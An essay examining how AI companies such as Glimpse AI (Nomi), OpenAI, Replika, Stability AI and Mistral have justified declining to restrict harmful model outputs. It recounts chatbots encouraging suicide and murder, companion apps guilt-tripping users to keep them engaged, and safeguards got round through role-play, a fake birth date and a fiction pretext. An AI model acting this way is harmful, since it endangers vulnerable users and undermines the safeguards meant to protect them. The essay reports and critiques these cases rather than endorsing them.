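# When AI developers decline to fix harmful outputs in the name of free expression

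## The Nomi case and what "censoring" a model can mean

Companies that build AI chatbots and image generators often learn from users, journalists or regulators that a product gives dangerous or abusive output. They usually respond with a patch, which is any change that stops or softens a known harmful output, from retraining the model to adding a warning message. Some companies have instead said that restricting the model would be censorship, or would treat adult users as children. Such disputes have arisen over image generators, models that anyone can download and alter, and companion chatbots, which companies sell as a friend, partner or confidant with a lasting personality. The arguments borrow from free-speech law and the philosophy of paternalism, both of which lawyers and philosophers developed for human speakers.

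In early 2025, Glimpse AI, the small company behind the companion chatbot Nomi, gave one of the clearest statements of the argument that fixing a model's harmful outputs would be censorship.

### Al Nowatzki's test

Eileen Guo reported the case in *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself* (MIT Technology Review, 6 February 2025). Al Nowatzki, a 46-year-old podcaster in Minnesota, had spent five months talking to "Erin", a girlfriend character he had set up on Nomi. He was not at risk of suicide. On his podcast, he gives dramatic readings of his conversations with chatbots. He pushes the chatbots into absurd situations to find their limits, partly, he says, to "mark off the dangerous spots".

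Before suicide came up, he had steered the conversation into a love-triangle plot in which another woman shot Erin dead, and had instructed the dead character to keep talking to him from the afterlife. When he wrote that he wanted to be where she was, the chatbot endorsed the idea. Its replies stayed favourable after he spelled out that this meant killing himself, and they went on to methods, with more detail when he pressed a little. Finally he asked for more direct encouragement, and the chatbot told him by name to kill himself.

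Nowatzki posted screenshots on Nomi's Discord channel. A volunteer moderator removed the post because of its subject and suggested a support ticket. In the ticket, Nowatzki said he hoped for a "hard stop" whenever suicide, or anything sounding like it, came up, and "at the VERY LEAST" wanted the chatbot's replies to include a message about 988, the US suicide and crisis line. A customer support specialist answered that "we don't want to put any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts", and that the company also cared about suicide awareness.

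Nowatzki wrote back that the bots had no thoughts or feelings and that there was nothing wrong with censoring them. He added that he would have expected the company to worry about lawsuits and its users. The specialist did not reply. For the next week, Nowatzki could not take part in the Discord chat, and nobody told him why.

Because the first test used an elaborate plot, Nowatzki wondered whether only a user who had spent months shaping a character could get such output. In early February he started again with a new character on default settings, and by his account it recommended methods of suicide within six prompts. He had also switched on a feature that lets Nomi characters send messages while the user is away, and the next day he found two. In the morning the character had supported his plan and told him to go through with it, and later it had praised his courage and urged him not to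 second-guess himself. This second run is the stronger evidence because it had neither the custom personality nor the storyline. It is still a single test by someone looking for a bad answer, but a person in real despair might well type the same messages.

Other users had already raised the matter on Nomi's Discord server, where Guo found several posts about suicide, the earliest from 2023. In November of that year, one user described a character that "went all in" on a suicide pact, then backed off and treated it as a joke when the user pressed. It is unclear whether anyone at Glimpse AI read those posts, and the company gave no direct answer when asked about them.

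### Glimpse AI's changing answers

Alex Cardinell, Glimpse AI's chief executive, did not answer detailed questions from Guo, including whether Nomi had any guardrails. An unnamed representative sent a statement that made a different argument from the one in the support ticket. The representative wrote that "simple word blocks" and blind refusals to discuss sensitive topics "have severe consequences of their own", and that the company preferred to teach the model to listen and to care about the user. In response to Nowatzki's results, the representative said "malicious users" could still try to get around the model's "prosocial instincts".

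The statement should be taken more seriously than the support reply, because it was about users rather than the model. Someone who finally admits to suicidal thoughts and gets a canned refusal may end up worse off. Sentio, an organisation that trains therapists, evaluated a chatbot that withdrew as users disclosed more suicide risk, and its researchers count withdrawal itself as a failure. But the statement addresses only Nowatzki's larger request. Showing a crisis-line message would not block any words or refuse any conversation. Search engines and social networks already show one automatically, as the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn pointed out when the story broke, and Glimpse AI never explained why Nomi could not.

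The company also had a commercial reason to leave Nomi unchanged. Glimpse AI funds itself, and Nomi had about 120,000 downloads, compared with 51 million for Character.AI, the most popular companion platform. Nomi's users spent an average of 41 minutes a day in conversation and praised the lack of filters as an advantage over competitors, so what the company defended as a principle was also a selling point. These facts are equally consistent with a sincere commitment and with cost avoidance, meaning declining to patch in order to save money, keep users or limit legal exposure, whatever reason the company gives.

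A second, much harsher test followed within two months. Raffaele Ciriello, a University of Sydney researcher who studies AI companions, described it in *An AI companion chatbot is inciting self-harm, sexual violence and terror attacks* (The Conversation, 2025). After a tip from a member of the public, he opened a free account with a false birth date and a throwaway email address, posed as a 45-year-old man, and set up a sexual role-play with a character he described as 16. In under 90 minutes, the chatbot accepted a change of the character's age to eight and produced advice on kidnapping and abusing a child, instructions for suicide and for a bomb attack in Sydney, and calls for racist and political killings.

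Ciriello deliberately asked for far worse things than Nowatzki had, so his test is weak evidence about ordinary conversations on Nomi, but good evidence that a determined user met no limit on what the chatbot would say. He also quoted the company's marketing claims that "Nomi is built on freedom of expression" and that AI must stay "unfiltered and uncensored" to live up to its potential. The support specialist's reply to Nowatzki matched this marketing, so it was not improvised.

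In its answer to Ciriello, however, Glimpse AI dropped the free-speech argument. The company wrote that users can easily jailbreak any major language model (trick it past its limits) and that this was a "bad-faith jailbreak attempt". It added that Nomi was for adults only and that several users credited it with saving their lives. It also complained that it had asked for the evidence and not received it. The Conversation replied that it had sent a detailed summary but withheld the full transcript because of confidentiality and legal liability. A company that advertises an unfiltered product cannot easily call it a trick when a user gets unfiltered output. The Google Play store's rating of the app for ages 12 and up also weakens the "adults only" defence.

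By August 2025, Cardinell had told an Australian radio programme that a "core AI update" had dealt with "many of the malicious attack vectors" and that the earlier reports were "likely outdated", according to McLennan (2025), in *AI chatbots accused of encouraging teen suicide as experts sound alarm*. The following month, ABC's *'We should kill him'* (2025) described a further test by Samuel McCarthy, an IT professional. He gave a Nomi character an interest in violence and knives, then posed as a 15-year-old who hated his father. The character urged him to kill his father, and kept doing so after he wrote that the situation was real. Glimpse AI did not respond to the programme. ABC did not date McCarthy's recording, so it is unclear whether the update had failed or came after the test.

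The fullest account came from Australia's online safety regulator, which sent formal notices to four companion chatbot companies, including Glimpse AI, in October 2025 and published their answers in March 2026 in eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. For July to September 2025, Glimpse AI reported seven staff, none dedicated to safety, though it said staff spent time on it. Nomi did not direct users to help when their prompts mentioned self-harm, so the small change Nowatzki had asked for was still missing some eight months later. Half of the models behind the service, including the company's own, had no checks for self-harm in prompts. Nor did Glimpse AI use sentiment analysis, a separate check for signs of distress in what users write. On this point, it told the regulator that a language model learns to detect distress during training and, if properly trained,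 is more capable of responding to it.

Glimpse AI told eSafety that it had held back models that failed its self-harm checks in testing. It said that after September it had also given every Nomi a hidden, permanent instruction to reject sexual material involving children and the encouragement of self-harm. The company has since promised eSafety further age checks. The regulator ran no technical tests to verify the company's claims.

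*Incident 1041* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, records that Glimpse AI "reportedly declined to implement stronger safety controls". That description was fair in February 2025 but is now incomplete, because the hidden instruction limits the same "language" that the company had said it did not want to censor.

### Kinds of patch

Glimpse AI had several patches to choose from, and they take very different amounts away from a user. They run roughly from mildest to strongest:

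1. A crisis message leaves the model free to answer and adds a helpline or a suggestion to seek support. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) commits the company's chatbot, Pi, to acknowledging a user's distress and pointing to local crisis services. A clinician interviewed in Psychiatric Times (2025) proposed a graded version, in which the chatbot first gauges urgency and offers an immediate connection to 988 only in an acute crisis.

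2. Changed instructions work through the system prompt, a text that the developer places before every conversation to set the model's role and limits. Rewriting it is quick and cheap and needs no training. The model can still depart from it, especially in a long conversation with a persistent user. Nomi's hidden instruction belongs here.

3. An output filter is a separate program that checks each reply before the user sees it and blocks what it classes as harmful. Character.AI reported filters of this kind on all its text, image and video models, with a pop-up that tells the user when one has acted. Some companies filter the user's message instead: Chai, another companion service, passes a flagged message to a second model trained to reply that the message was inappropriate.

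4. Retraining alters the model itself, so that the harmful output becomes less likely in the first place. Chai, for example, used what it calls a "Family Friendly Score" to penalise toxic replies during training. Retraining reaches every user at once, and outsiders have no easy way to find out what else it changed.

5. An age limit leaves the output as it is for adults and shuts minors out. Its strength depends on the check behind it. Nomi's was a birth date that the user typed in, which is how Ciriello got past it.

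6. Withdrawal of a feature takes the thing away altogether. Character.AI ended chat for Australian users under 18 in early 2026. For Nomi, a narrow withdrawal would have meant switching off the messages that characters send on their own, which is how Nowatzki received his two follow-ups.

The order is only approximate. An age check may require adults to prove their identity without changing any output, whereas a clumsy filter can disrupt a novelist's work. Companies also combine patches, and a patch that becomes a standing measure is a safeguard, or guardrail. Still, the patches differ enough that an objection to one may not apply to another. Nowatzki had asked for a much stronger measure or, failing that, something near the top of the list, and Glimpse AI called both requests "censorship".

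### Whose speech, and who is stopping it

In its core sense, censorship means that an authority stops people from saying, publishing or reading something and enforces the ban with penalties such as a fine, a prison term or the loss of a licence. The First Amendment, which bars government in the US from abridging free speech, protects against this kind of censorship but does not restrict private companies.

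People also use the word "censorship" for private suppression, as when a social network deletes a user's post or a publisher drops a book under pressure. That use is legitimate, because a company with a large enough audience can silence someone quite effectively. But in those cases the company is suppressing somebody else's speech. A newspaper that cuts a paragraph from its own editorial, or a games studio that rewrites a character's lines, is editing its own product, and hardly anyone would call that censorship.

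Nowatzki's ticket was a request for this last sort of editing. A customer was asking a company to change a product it had trained, instructed and sold, and no official had demanded the change. Ciriello answered the free-speech claim by listing exceptions to the First Amendment, such as incitement and threats. This concedes too much, because those exceptions define what a government may punish, and a company does not need one to change its own chatbot.

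A fix is censorship only if it restricts someone's expression. The support specialist said that expression was the model's own, and critics reply that a model has no speech to censor. Users are a better candidate, since they write half of every conversation and many of them are composing fiction or confiding something they would tell nobody else. eSafety's *Nomi.AI*, a guide for the public, describes an 18-plus service that allows sexual and violent themes, and a filter that is too broad takes something of value from adults who came for those themes. Blocking every mention of suicide would also keep the people who most need to raise the subject from doing so. These are objections to particular fixes, though, and they don't apply to adding a phone number.

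The government is involved again when a law requires the change. JanitorAI, another chatbot platform, introduced age checks in Australia, Brazil and Britain during 2026, and told users in *Age Verification for Australia, Brazil, and the UK* that the check was "a legal requirement — not a product choice". The check would have been ordinary product design if JanitorAI had adopted it freely, but under legal threat it becomes a state restriction that a company carries out. A free-speech objection is then at least correctly directed at the state, whether or not it succeeds.

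The law on crisis messages has changed since Nowatzki wrote his ticket. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* forbids a companion chatbot to engage with users unless its operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referral to a crisis service. In Australia, codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots to provide crisis and mental health information. A company that defies a direction to comply risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, according to eSafety. In both places, the reply Glimpse AI gave in early 2025 would now raise legal questions as well as customer service ones. Companies have begun to test how far the Constitution shields them from such legal consequences. Character.AI, for example, invoked the First Amendment against a wrongful-death suit.

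### Declining, fixing in part, and opposing a law

Public argument over these cases tends to run together three acts that call for separate judgement.

A developer refuses to intervene when it declines to fix an output after being notified of the harm. A company that has never heard of a fault has not refused to fix it. Old posts on a busy Discord server may not count as notice, but a support ticket that describes the output and asks for a specific remedy clearly does. Silence after such a ticket can also amount to refusal. Glimpse AI never told Nowatzki no, but it said that it did not want censorship, stopped answering, and did not include the helpline message.

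A developer may also fix the output in part, as Glimpse AI had by the time it answered the Australian regulator. It had an instruction against encouraging self-harm but, through at least September 2025, did not refer users to a crisis service. A partial fix can be the first stage of a full one, a considered compromise with users who want open conversation, or a way to end a complaint with little effort. To tell which it is, one mainly needs to know what the complainant asked for, what the company changed, and whether the output came back when someone tested again. Cardinell's reference to "many of the malicious attack vectors" included none of this information.

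Finally, a developer may fix the output and still oppose a law that would require the fix. Suppose a company voluntarily adds a helpline message to its chatbot, then lobbies against a statute like California's, arguing that fixed legal wording would stop it from adopting something better when clinicians find it. The company isn't being hypocritical, because it already protects its users and is making its free-speech argument to a government, the only party the First Amendment restrains.

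Chub AI, one of the four companies that the Australian regulator questioned, did nearly the reverse. It told eSafety that it had blocked explicit characters for Australian users from July 2025. Until it withdrew from Australia that October, people who searched for some of its characters saw a notice that the law restricted the content, followed by the advice "Please use a VPN", a tool that disguises a user's location. Chub AI had a restriction in place and opposed the law behind it, but it would presumably remove the block if that law were repealed, whereas the principled lobbyist would keep the helpline message even if no law required it.

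## The case for leaving adult users free

A better argument than Glimpse AI's is that adults are entitled to decide what they discuss with a chatbot, and that a company harms them when it narrows the conversation for their own good. Glimpse AI's support reply was easier to dismiss because it defended the model's "language and thoughts". OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has defended adults' freedom to choose in its published rules and in statements by its chief executive, Sam Altman. It also faces a lawsuit in which the parents of a 16-year-old blame those rules for his death.

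### From autonomy to the limits set for everyone

The argument begins with autonomy, a person's authority over their own life. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that society may restrain an adult to prevent harm to others, but that the adult's own good is "not a sufficient warrant". Most of what people do with a chatbot is the kind of conduct Mill wanted to protect. Someone who asks for a violent story, a frank account of a drug's effects or a sexual fantasy receives text that nobody else has to see. The principle does not protect requests for help in hurting someone, so even its firmest supporters can accept a refusal to explain how to build a bomb.

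Defenders of adult freedom argue that an AI company's scale makes its restrictions matter, even though a company, unlike a state, does not force anyone. If a bookshop declines to stock a novel, the customer can buy it elsewhere. But the Los Angeles Times (2025) put ChatGPT's users at 700 million a week, so a rule that OpenAI adopts for all of them determines what much of the public can discuss with the tool they know best. OpenAI accepts some of this argument. It compared AI to "basic internet infrastructure" in the February version of its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave. For that reason, it said it would impose rules that nobody can override only where it believed them necessary.

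Privacy adds to the case, because people want to ask a machine about things they would be ashamed to raise with a person. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues had participants talk to an animated interviewer on a screen, telling some that a person was operating it and others that it was fully automated. Those who believed it was automated reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves and showed sadness more openly. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), Altman likened personal conversations with AI to those with a doctor or a lawyer and argued that they deserve similar protection. If a chatbot refuses to discuss a sensitive subject, people with nobody else to ask lose the most, such as a man questioning his sexuality in a small town.

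Some users say that these conversations kept them alive. Bethanie Maples and colleagues, in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, and 3% reported that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The students had chosen the app and reported their own outcomes, and the survey had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many would have recovered anyway. Still, ending every conversation at the first mention of suicide would have cut off these students too.

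Restricting people for their own good can also insult them. In *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued that paternalism is wrong largely because of the attitude behind it: one person takes over a matter that properly belongs to another, believing themselves better able to handle it. On this view, a company can wrong a user without harming her. If a crime novelist asks about poisons and gets a helpline number, she loses only a few seconds, but the company has treated her as a danger to herself.

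OpenAI has tried to write this concern into its rules. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model dwells on the need to justify the business ethically. In the October version of the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI also tells the model never to question users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse.

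The argument's last step is that the needs of vulnerable people should not set the limit for everyone. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that banned selling books to the general public if they might corrupt the young. Justice Felix Frankfurter objected that the law would reduce adults to reading "only what is fit for children". The ruling restrained a government, but the same fairness objection applies to a company's rules. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A ban on discussing suicide would therefore mostly affect other people, including bereaved relatives, nurses and novelists.

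The same estimate also poses a problem for the argument, since 0.15% of 700 million is about a million people every week, too many to dismiss. Defenders of adult freedom have to show that a company can protect these vulnerable users while restricting everyone else less than a ban would. Much of the dispute over OpenAI is about whether its protections are good enough.

### How OpenAI wrote the principle into its rules

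The February 2025 *Model Spec* committed OpenAI to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as was safe and feasible. It did so by ranking instructions. Platform rules ranked highest, and nobody outside OpenAI could override them. The instructions of developers who build products on the model came next, then those of users, and then guidelines, which context alone could override. For instance, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. OpenAI wrote that it preferred to put as many instructions as possible at this lowest level to "avoid being paternalistic". When it announced the new version, OpenAI promised freedom to explore and debate "without arbitrary restrictions", with guardrails against real harm.

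By March 2026 OpenAI was giving a further reason, about its own power. If it trained models to obey or disobey according to its view of what is good for society, it wrote, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This argument is stronger than the one from autonomy in one respect, because it holds even if users often choose badly. But OpenAI cannot avoid moral choices by leaving more to users, because it still has to decide what the model does when the user has expressed no preference, and which requests the model refuses regardless of what the user says.

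In its 2025 rules, OpenAI was also open about its commercial interests. It listed protecting itself from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals, and it expected developers who restricted their users too heavily to be "less competitive in an open market". Giving users freedom therefore served OpenAI's business as well as its principles, much as the lack of filters did for Nomi.

Altman gave the best-known statement of the principle on 16 September 2025, when he wrote that his company's internal phrase for it was "Treat our adult users like adults". His examples separate what the model does by default from what it does on request. ChatGPT should not flirt much by default, but it should flirt with an adult who asks. It should not give instructions for suicide by default, but it should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. Altman called the second example much more difficult,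 and it turned out to be close to the facts of the lawsuit against his company.

### The adult mode that has not arrived

A month later, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December 2025. He had already conceded that the existing limits made the chatbot "less useful/enjoyable to many users" (Storyboard18, *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*). When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*).

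The company's rules did not yet match his position. The *Model Spec* of 27 October 2025 still barred erotica except in scientific, historical, artistic and similar contexts, and users could not lift the ban. In the same document, OpenAI said that many people had asked for a "grown-up mode" since 2024, and that it was exploring how to provide one while keeping "a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

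OpenAI then narrowed the plan and delayed it. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* described a text-only feature and reported that the company's own council on wellbeing appeared to oppose it. The launch moved from December to early 2026, and then OpenAI put it on hold indefinitely, which TechSpot reported the company had confirmed to the press. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* found that the project still had no launch date and that the old restrictions on erotica still applied.

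OpenAI's explanation for the delay matters more to the argument than the delay itself. *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*, in Tom's Guide, quotes a spokesperson who said the company wanted to concentrate on work that was "a higher priority for more users", such as gains in intelligence and personality. The spokesperson added that OpenAI still believed in treating adults like adults and that "getting the experience right" would take longer. A pause to build reliable age checks would have fitted that principle well, but a company that thought it was wronging its adult users every day would probably not rank the remedy below personality improvements. OpenAI seems to have treated erotica as a desirable feature that could wait, which is a reasonable commercial decision but a much weaker commitment than Altman's language suggested.

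### What the Raine lawsuit disputes

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork, according to the *First Amended Complaint* that his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed against OpenAI and Altman. He took his own life in April 2025, aged 16, after discussing suicide methods with the chatbot. His parents sued in August and amended the suit in October to allege that OpenAI had weakened its rules on self-harm before he died.

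The family points to two changes. The first came in May 2024, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the suit. TIME reported that guidelines from July 2022 had told the model to refuse conversations about self-harm with a phrase such as "I can't answer that". The new text said that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation". Futurism quoted it as saying that the chatbot should also give users a space "to feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources where applicable. The second change came in February 2025, two months before Adam's death, when the family alleges that OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) also described this allegation.

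The change of wording between 2022 and 2024 is documented, but OpenAI's motive and the effect on Adam are allegations. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, told TIME that the company had made an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". The family will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. OpenAI denies the allegations. In its court answer of November 2025, it blamed misuse of the product and said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

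The documents alone cannot establish the motive for the rule against quitting the conversation. Such a rule would keep a user online for longer, as the family says. It would also spare someone in despair a blunt refusal, which Glimpse AI was concerned about when it defended Nomi.

A change in a published rule also does not prove a change in the model. The first draft of the rules, OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), came with a note that the company had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although parts drew on documents OpenAI had already used in training. Internal training records would be far better evidence of what GPT-4o had learned to do than the published text.

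Five days after the family amended its complaint, OpenAI published the October 2025 version of its rules, which includes the line "The assistant must not encourage or enable self-harm." This rule has the highest rank, so no developer or user can switch it off. It applies when a user hints at self-harm as well as when they state it plainly. If someone mentions losing a job and being unable to pay the rent, then asks where to buy something that could be used for self-harm, the model should respond to the danger and withhold the shopping advice. It should advise anyone in imminent danger to get immediate help.

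The wording that the family attacks also remains, in a separate section on mental health, and has become firmer. OpenAI wrote that the assistant "should never change or quit the conversation", where the 2024 text had "should not". The replies OpenAI marks as violations include one that changes the subject and one that merely recommends a therapist and a helpline. OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* again in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries in its *Model Release Notes* mention new guidance for teenagers and smaller edits, but no change to the self-harm rule for adults.

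The Raines want the opposite of that instruction. According to the Los Angeles Times, they ask that ChatGPT automatically end any conversation in which suicide or self-harm methods come up. The two positions can be partly reconciled, because a model can keep talking to a suicidal person and still refuse to discuss methods. In OpenAI's own sample answer to a question about painless methods, the model declines, gives the 988 crisis line and offers to keep listening.

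This distinction is difficult to apply to fiction. Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in August 2025 that Adam had got past ChatGPT's safeguards by saying his questions were for a story, an idea the chatbot had given him. Three weeks later, Altman closed the fiction exception for teenagers and kept it for adults. But an adult in despair can use the same pretext. The exception is easier to defend if it covers only what a story needs. A novelist can write a truthful and upsetting suicide scene without a procedure that would work if a reader followed it, so she would lose very little if a model left the procedure out.

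### Replika's sudden restriction

The experience of Replika users in 2023 supports the argument that restriction does harm. Luka, Replika's maker, had let users role-play romance and sex with their AI companions, and it charged for the romantic settings. In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. That same month, Luka removed erotic role-play for everyone. Companions that had been affectionate for months or years began to deflect their users' advances. People wrote on Reddit that their partner had been replaced by a stranger, and the forum's moderators posted links to suicide-prevention services.

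Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied the episode in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). They analysed what users posted online around the time of the change, then ran experiments to test their explanation. They found that many users felt the chatbot was no longer the same individual after the update. The more strongly users felt this, the more they mourned the old companion and the less they valued the new one. In the experiments, users reported feeling closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend, and said they would mourn its loss more than that of various other products.

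The grief was real, but it is not clear evidence against restriction. People who post on a Replika forum are likely to be more attached than the average user, and posts written in the first weeks cannot show how many suffered lasting harm. The researchers also attribute the grief to the change in the chatbot's personality rather than the loss of sexual content. A later episode supports this explanation. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and users grieved in much the same terms, although the company had not forbidden any subject. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

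Much of the harm at Replika may therefore have come from how Luka made the change. In March 2023, the company's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, acknowledged that the abrupt change had been "incredibly hurtful" and restored the old version for people who had joined before February. Luka could have closed the feature to new users from the start and given existing users notice and a choice. A defender of adult freedom would conclude that a company takes on obligations when it sells someone a relationship. It may still change the product, but it should not do so overnight when people rely on it.

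### Minors, people in crisis and products that deepen attachment

These arguments assume a competent adult making a free choice. Critics reply that many of the worst cases involve children, people in acute distress, or users whose attachment the product itself has encouraged. Mill himself excluded children from his principle, and he allowed a passer-by to seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since the man does not want to fall into the river.

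For teenagers, Altman wrote, OpenAI puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom. The company estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, applies the under-18 rules when in doubt, and may ask for identification in some places. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model refuses to engage in immersive sexual or violent role-play or to help conceal harm. A separate ChatGPT for Teens followed in August 2026.

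This division is the natural reply to the objection, because it protects children without treating everyone as a child. But it only works if the age checks and the restricted version work. In October, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had tested the teen version and found that its guardrails did not work as promised. Nine days later, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The claims in these suits are also allegations. Some adults will also have to hand over identification to be treated as adults, which Altman called a privacy compromise but thought worthwhile.

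People in crisis are harder to separate from everyone else, because an adult who is competent one day may be in danger a few days later. Suicidal feelings often pass, and someone who has them may be as mistaken about his or her own wishes as Mill's traveller is about the bridge. A defender of autonomy can therefore accept a good deal of intervention, provided that it responds to signs of danger in the particular person. OpenAI has moved in this direction by training ChatGPT to carry forward short safety notes from earlier in a conversation or from previous ones, so that it can de-escalate or withhold details when a seemingly harmless question follows worrying remarks. Such a system leaves the novelist and the nurse mostly undisturbed, but it requires the company to watch for distress in private conversations, which is in tension with the promise of privacy that made those conversations valuable.

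Attachment is the most serious problem for the argument, because the product can shape the choices that autonomy is supposed to protect. In *Too human and not human enough* (2022), Linnea Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 posts about mental health from Replika's Reddit forum. Some users had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and felt it had needs they had to look after. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six companion apps. In more than a third, the chatbot responded with a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In their experiments, such tactics raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

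The journalist Mike Elgan made a related charge against OpenAI when it released the teen version of ChatGPT, which is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) took this restriction as proof that the company can switch off harmful features at will and chooses to leave them on for adults. The inference is hasty, because something unsuitable for a 14-year-old may be perfectly good for a 40-year-old, so offering both versions is not an admission that the adult one is harmful. OpenAI has also adopted some limits for everyone. Since October 2025, one of its highest-ranking rules has discouraged language that could foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, and the company now tests new models for such reliance before release.

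But Elgan does identify output that the autonomy argument cannot justify. Altman's examples involve things an adult asks for. Someone who wants a chatbot to play a jealous lover can ask for that, and a company that refuses has to explain why. Hardly anyone asks for a guilt trip when they try to end a conversation, or for a message the next morning supporting a plan to die, like the one Nomi sent Al Nowatzki. A company can remove those without overriding any adult's choice.

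## The case for releasing open models without filters

OpenAI and Glimpse AI control the services that run their chatbots, so either company can change what all of its users receive. Some developers deliberately give up that control by publishing open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Several have also declined to limit what their models will produce. They believe that a model is a general tool, that its maker should not decide how people use it, and that anyone who misuses it should be held responsible for the result.

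### Why some developers leave the limits to users

In *Uncensored Models* (2023), Eric Hartford, an engineer who publishes "uncensored" versions of other developers' models, wrote, "It's my computer, it should do what I want." His toaster, car and knife did what he wanted, and he saw no reason why a model on his own machine should argue with him. He told readers that they were responsible for what they did with an uncensored model's output, just as they would be with a knife, a car or a lighter.

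Hartford's first reason, though, was cultural. Many open models at the time were trained on ChatGPT's answers, and he thought they had absorbed the values of American popular culture and a progressive political bias from them. He argued that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve their own model. Research gives this complaint some support. *Scopes of Alignment* (2025), a paper on how developers train values into models, cites studies finding that the morality of multilingual models mostly reflects the cultures whose languages supply the most text. But the complaint is an argument for letting communities choose a model's limits, and some would choose stricter ones. A religious school's model, for example, might refuse more than ChatGPT does. Hartford's answer was that each community needs a model without limits from which to build its own.

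Others start from distrust of the companies that set the limits. An essay in Reboot argued that all alignment, the training that fits a model to its developer's intentions, is censorship, and that calling it "alignment" hides the producers' growing power. It pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models refuse to answer politically sensitive questions. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy in December 2026, presents such models as the only thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism. This is the most persuasive of the reasons, because a government can pressure a handful of companies much more easily than it can pressure thousands of people who each hold a copy.

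Developers also argue that open models help research. In a statement to the US Senate, Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, wrote that open release lets independent researchers and ordinary developers adapt the company's models. This is a good reason to publish the weights but a weaker reason to leave out safeguards, since researchers can also study a model that has them.

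Finally, nobody can recall a released model, and defenders of open release count this as a benefit. Hartford later helped to train Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*. Its model card (the documentation page that accompanies a download) says that the big providers change or retire their models without warning and break the software that depends on them. A downloaded copy stays the same, so if Replika's users had held their own copies in 2023, Luka could not have changed their companions overnight.

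### Stability AI and Stable Diffusion

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022. OpenAI's rival generator, DALL-E 2, would not make images of specific people or of politically sensitive subjects, and Google had withheld its own model, Imagen, because of the risk of misuse. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, objected to these companies making such decisions. He told the columnist Parmy Olson, whose article ran in the Taipei Times (2022), that "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto" should not control such models. He expected 99 percent of users to have good intentions. When Olson raised the disruption his product might cause, he replied that "the instability and chaos was coming anyway". That October, the podcast Hard Fork (2022) quoted him calling Stable Diffusion "one of the ultimate tools for freedom of expression".

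Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* announced a safety classifier, a program that screens out unwanted images. It was on by default, but users could easily adjust it, and the accompanying licence made ethical and legal use "your responsibility".

Within about three months, in November 2022, Stability AI released a more restrictive version, Stable Diffusion 2.0. The company had cleaned the training data to make sexual images harder to produce. Meyer (2022) reports in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint* that Mostaque told users the company had to prevent either images of children or pornography, because a model that could produce both was too dangerous. Critics accused him of censorship, as he had accused others. The new version also made it harder to depict celebrities or imitate named artists, and Meyer thought it reasonable to assume that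 the company made those changes for fear of lawsuits.

Stability AI has since moved further from its founder's position. It still releases open models, but its *Stable Safety* describes filters on training data and on the prompts and outputs of its hosted services. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bans all sexually explicit content, even for people who run the models on their own machines.

### Mistral's first model

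The French company Mistral AI released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023. Its accompanying statement, *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), called community-backed development "the surest path to fight censorship and bias" and promised an alternative to an "emerging AI oligopoly". Businesses that built on the model could set their own guardrails and editorial tone, and outsiders could audit it for flaws.

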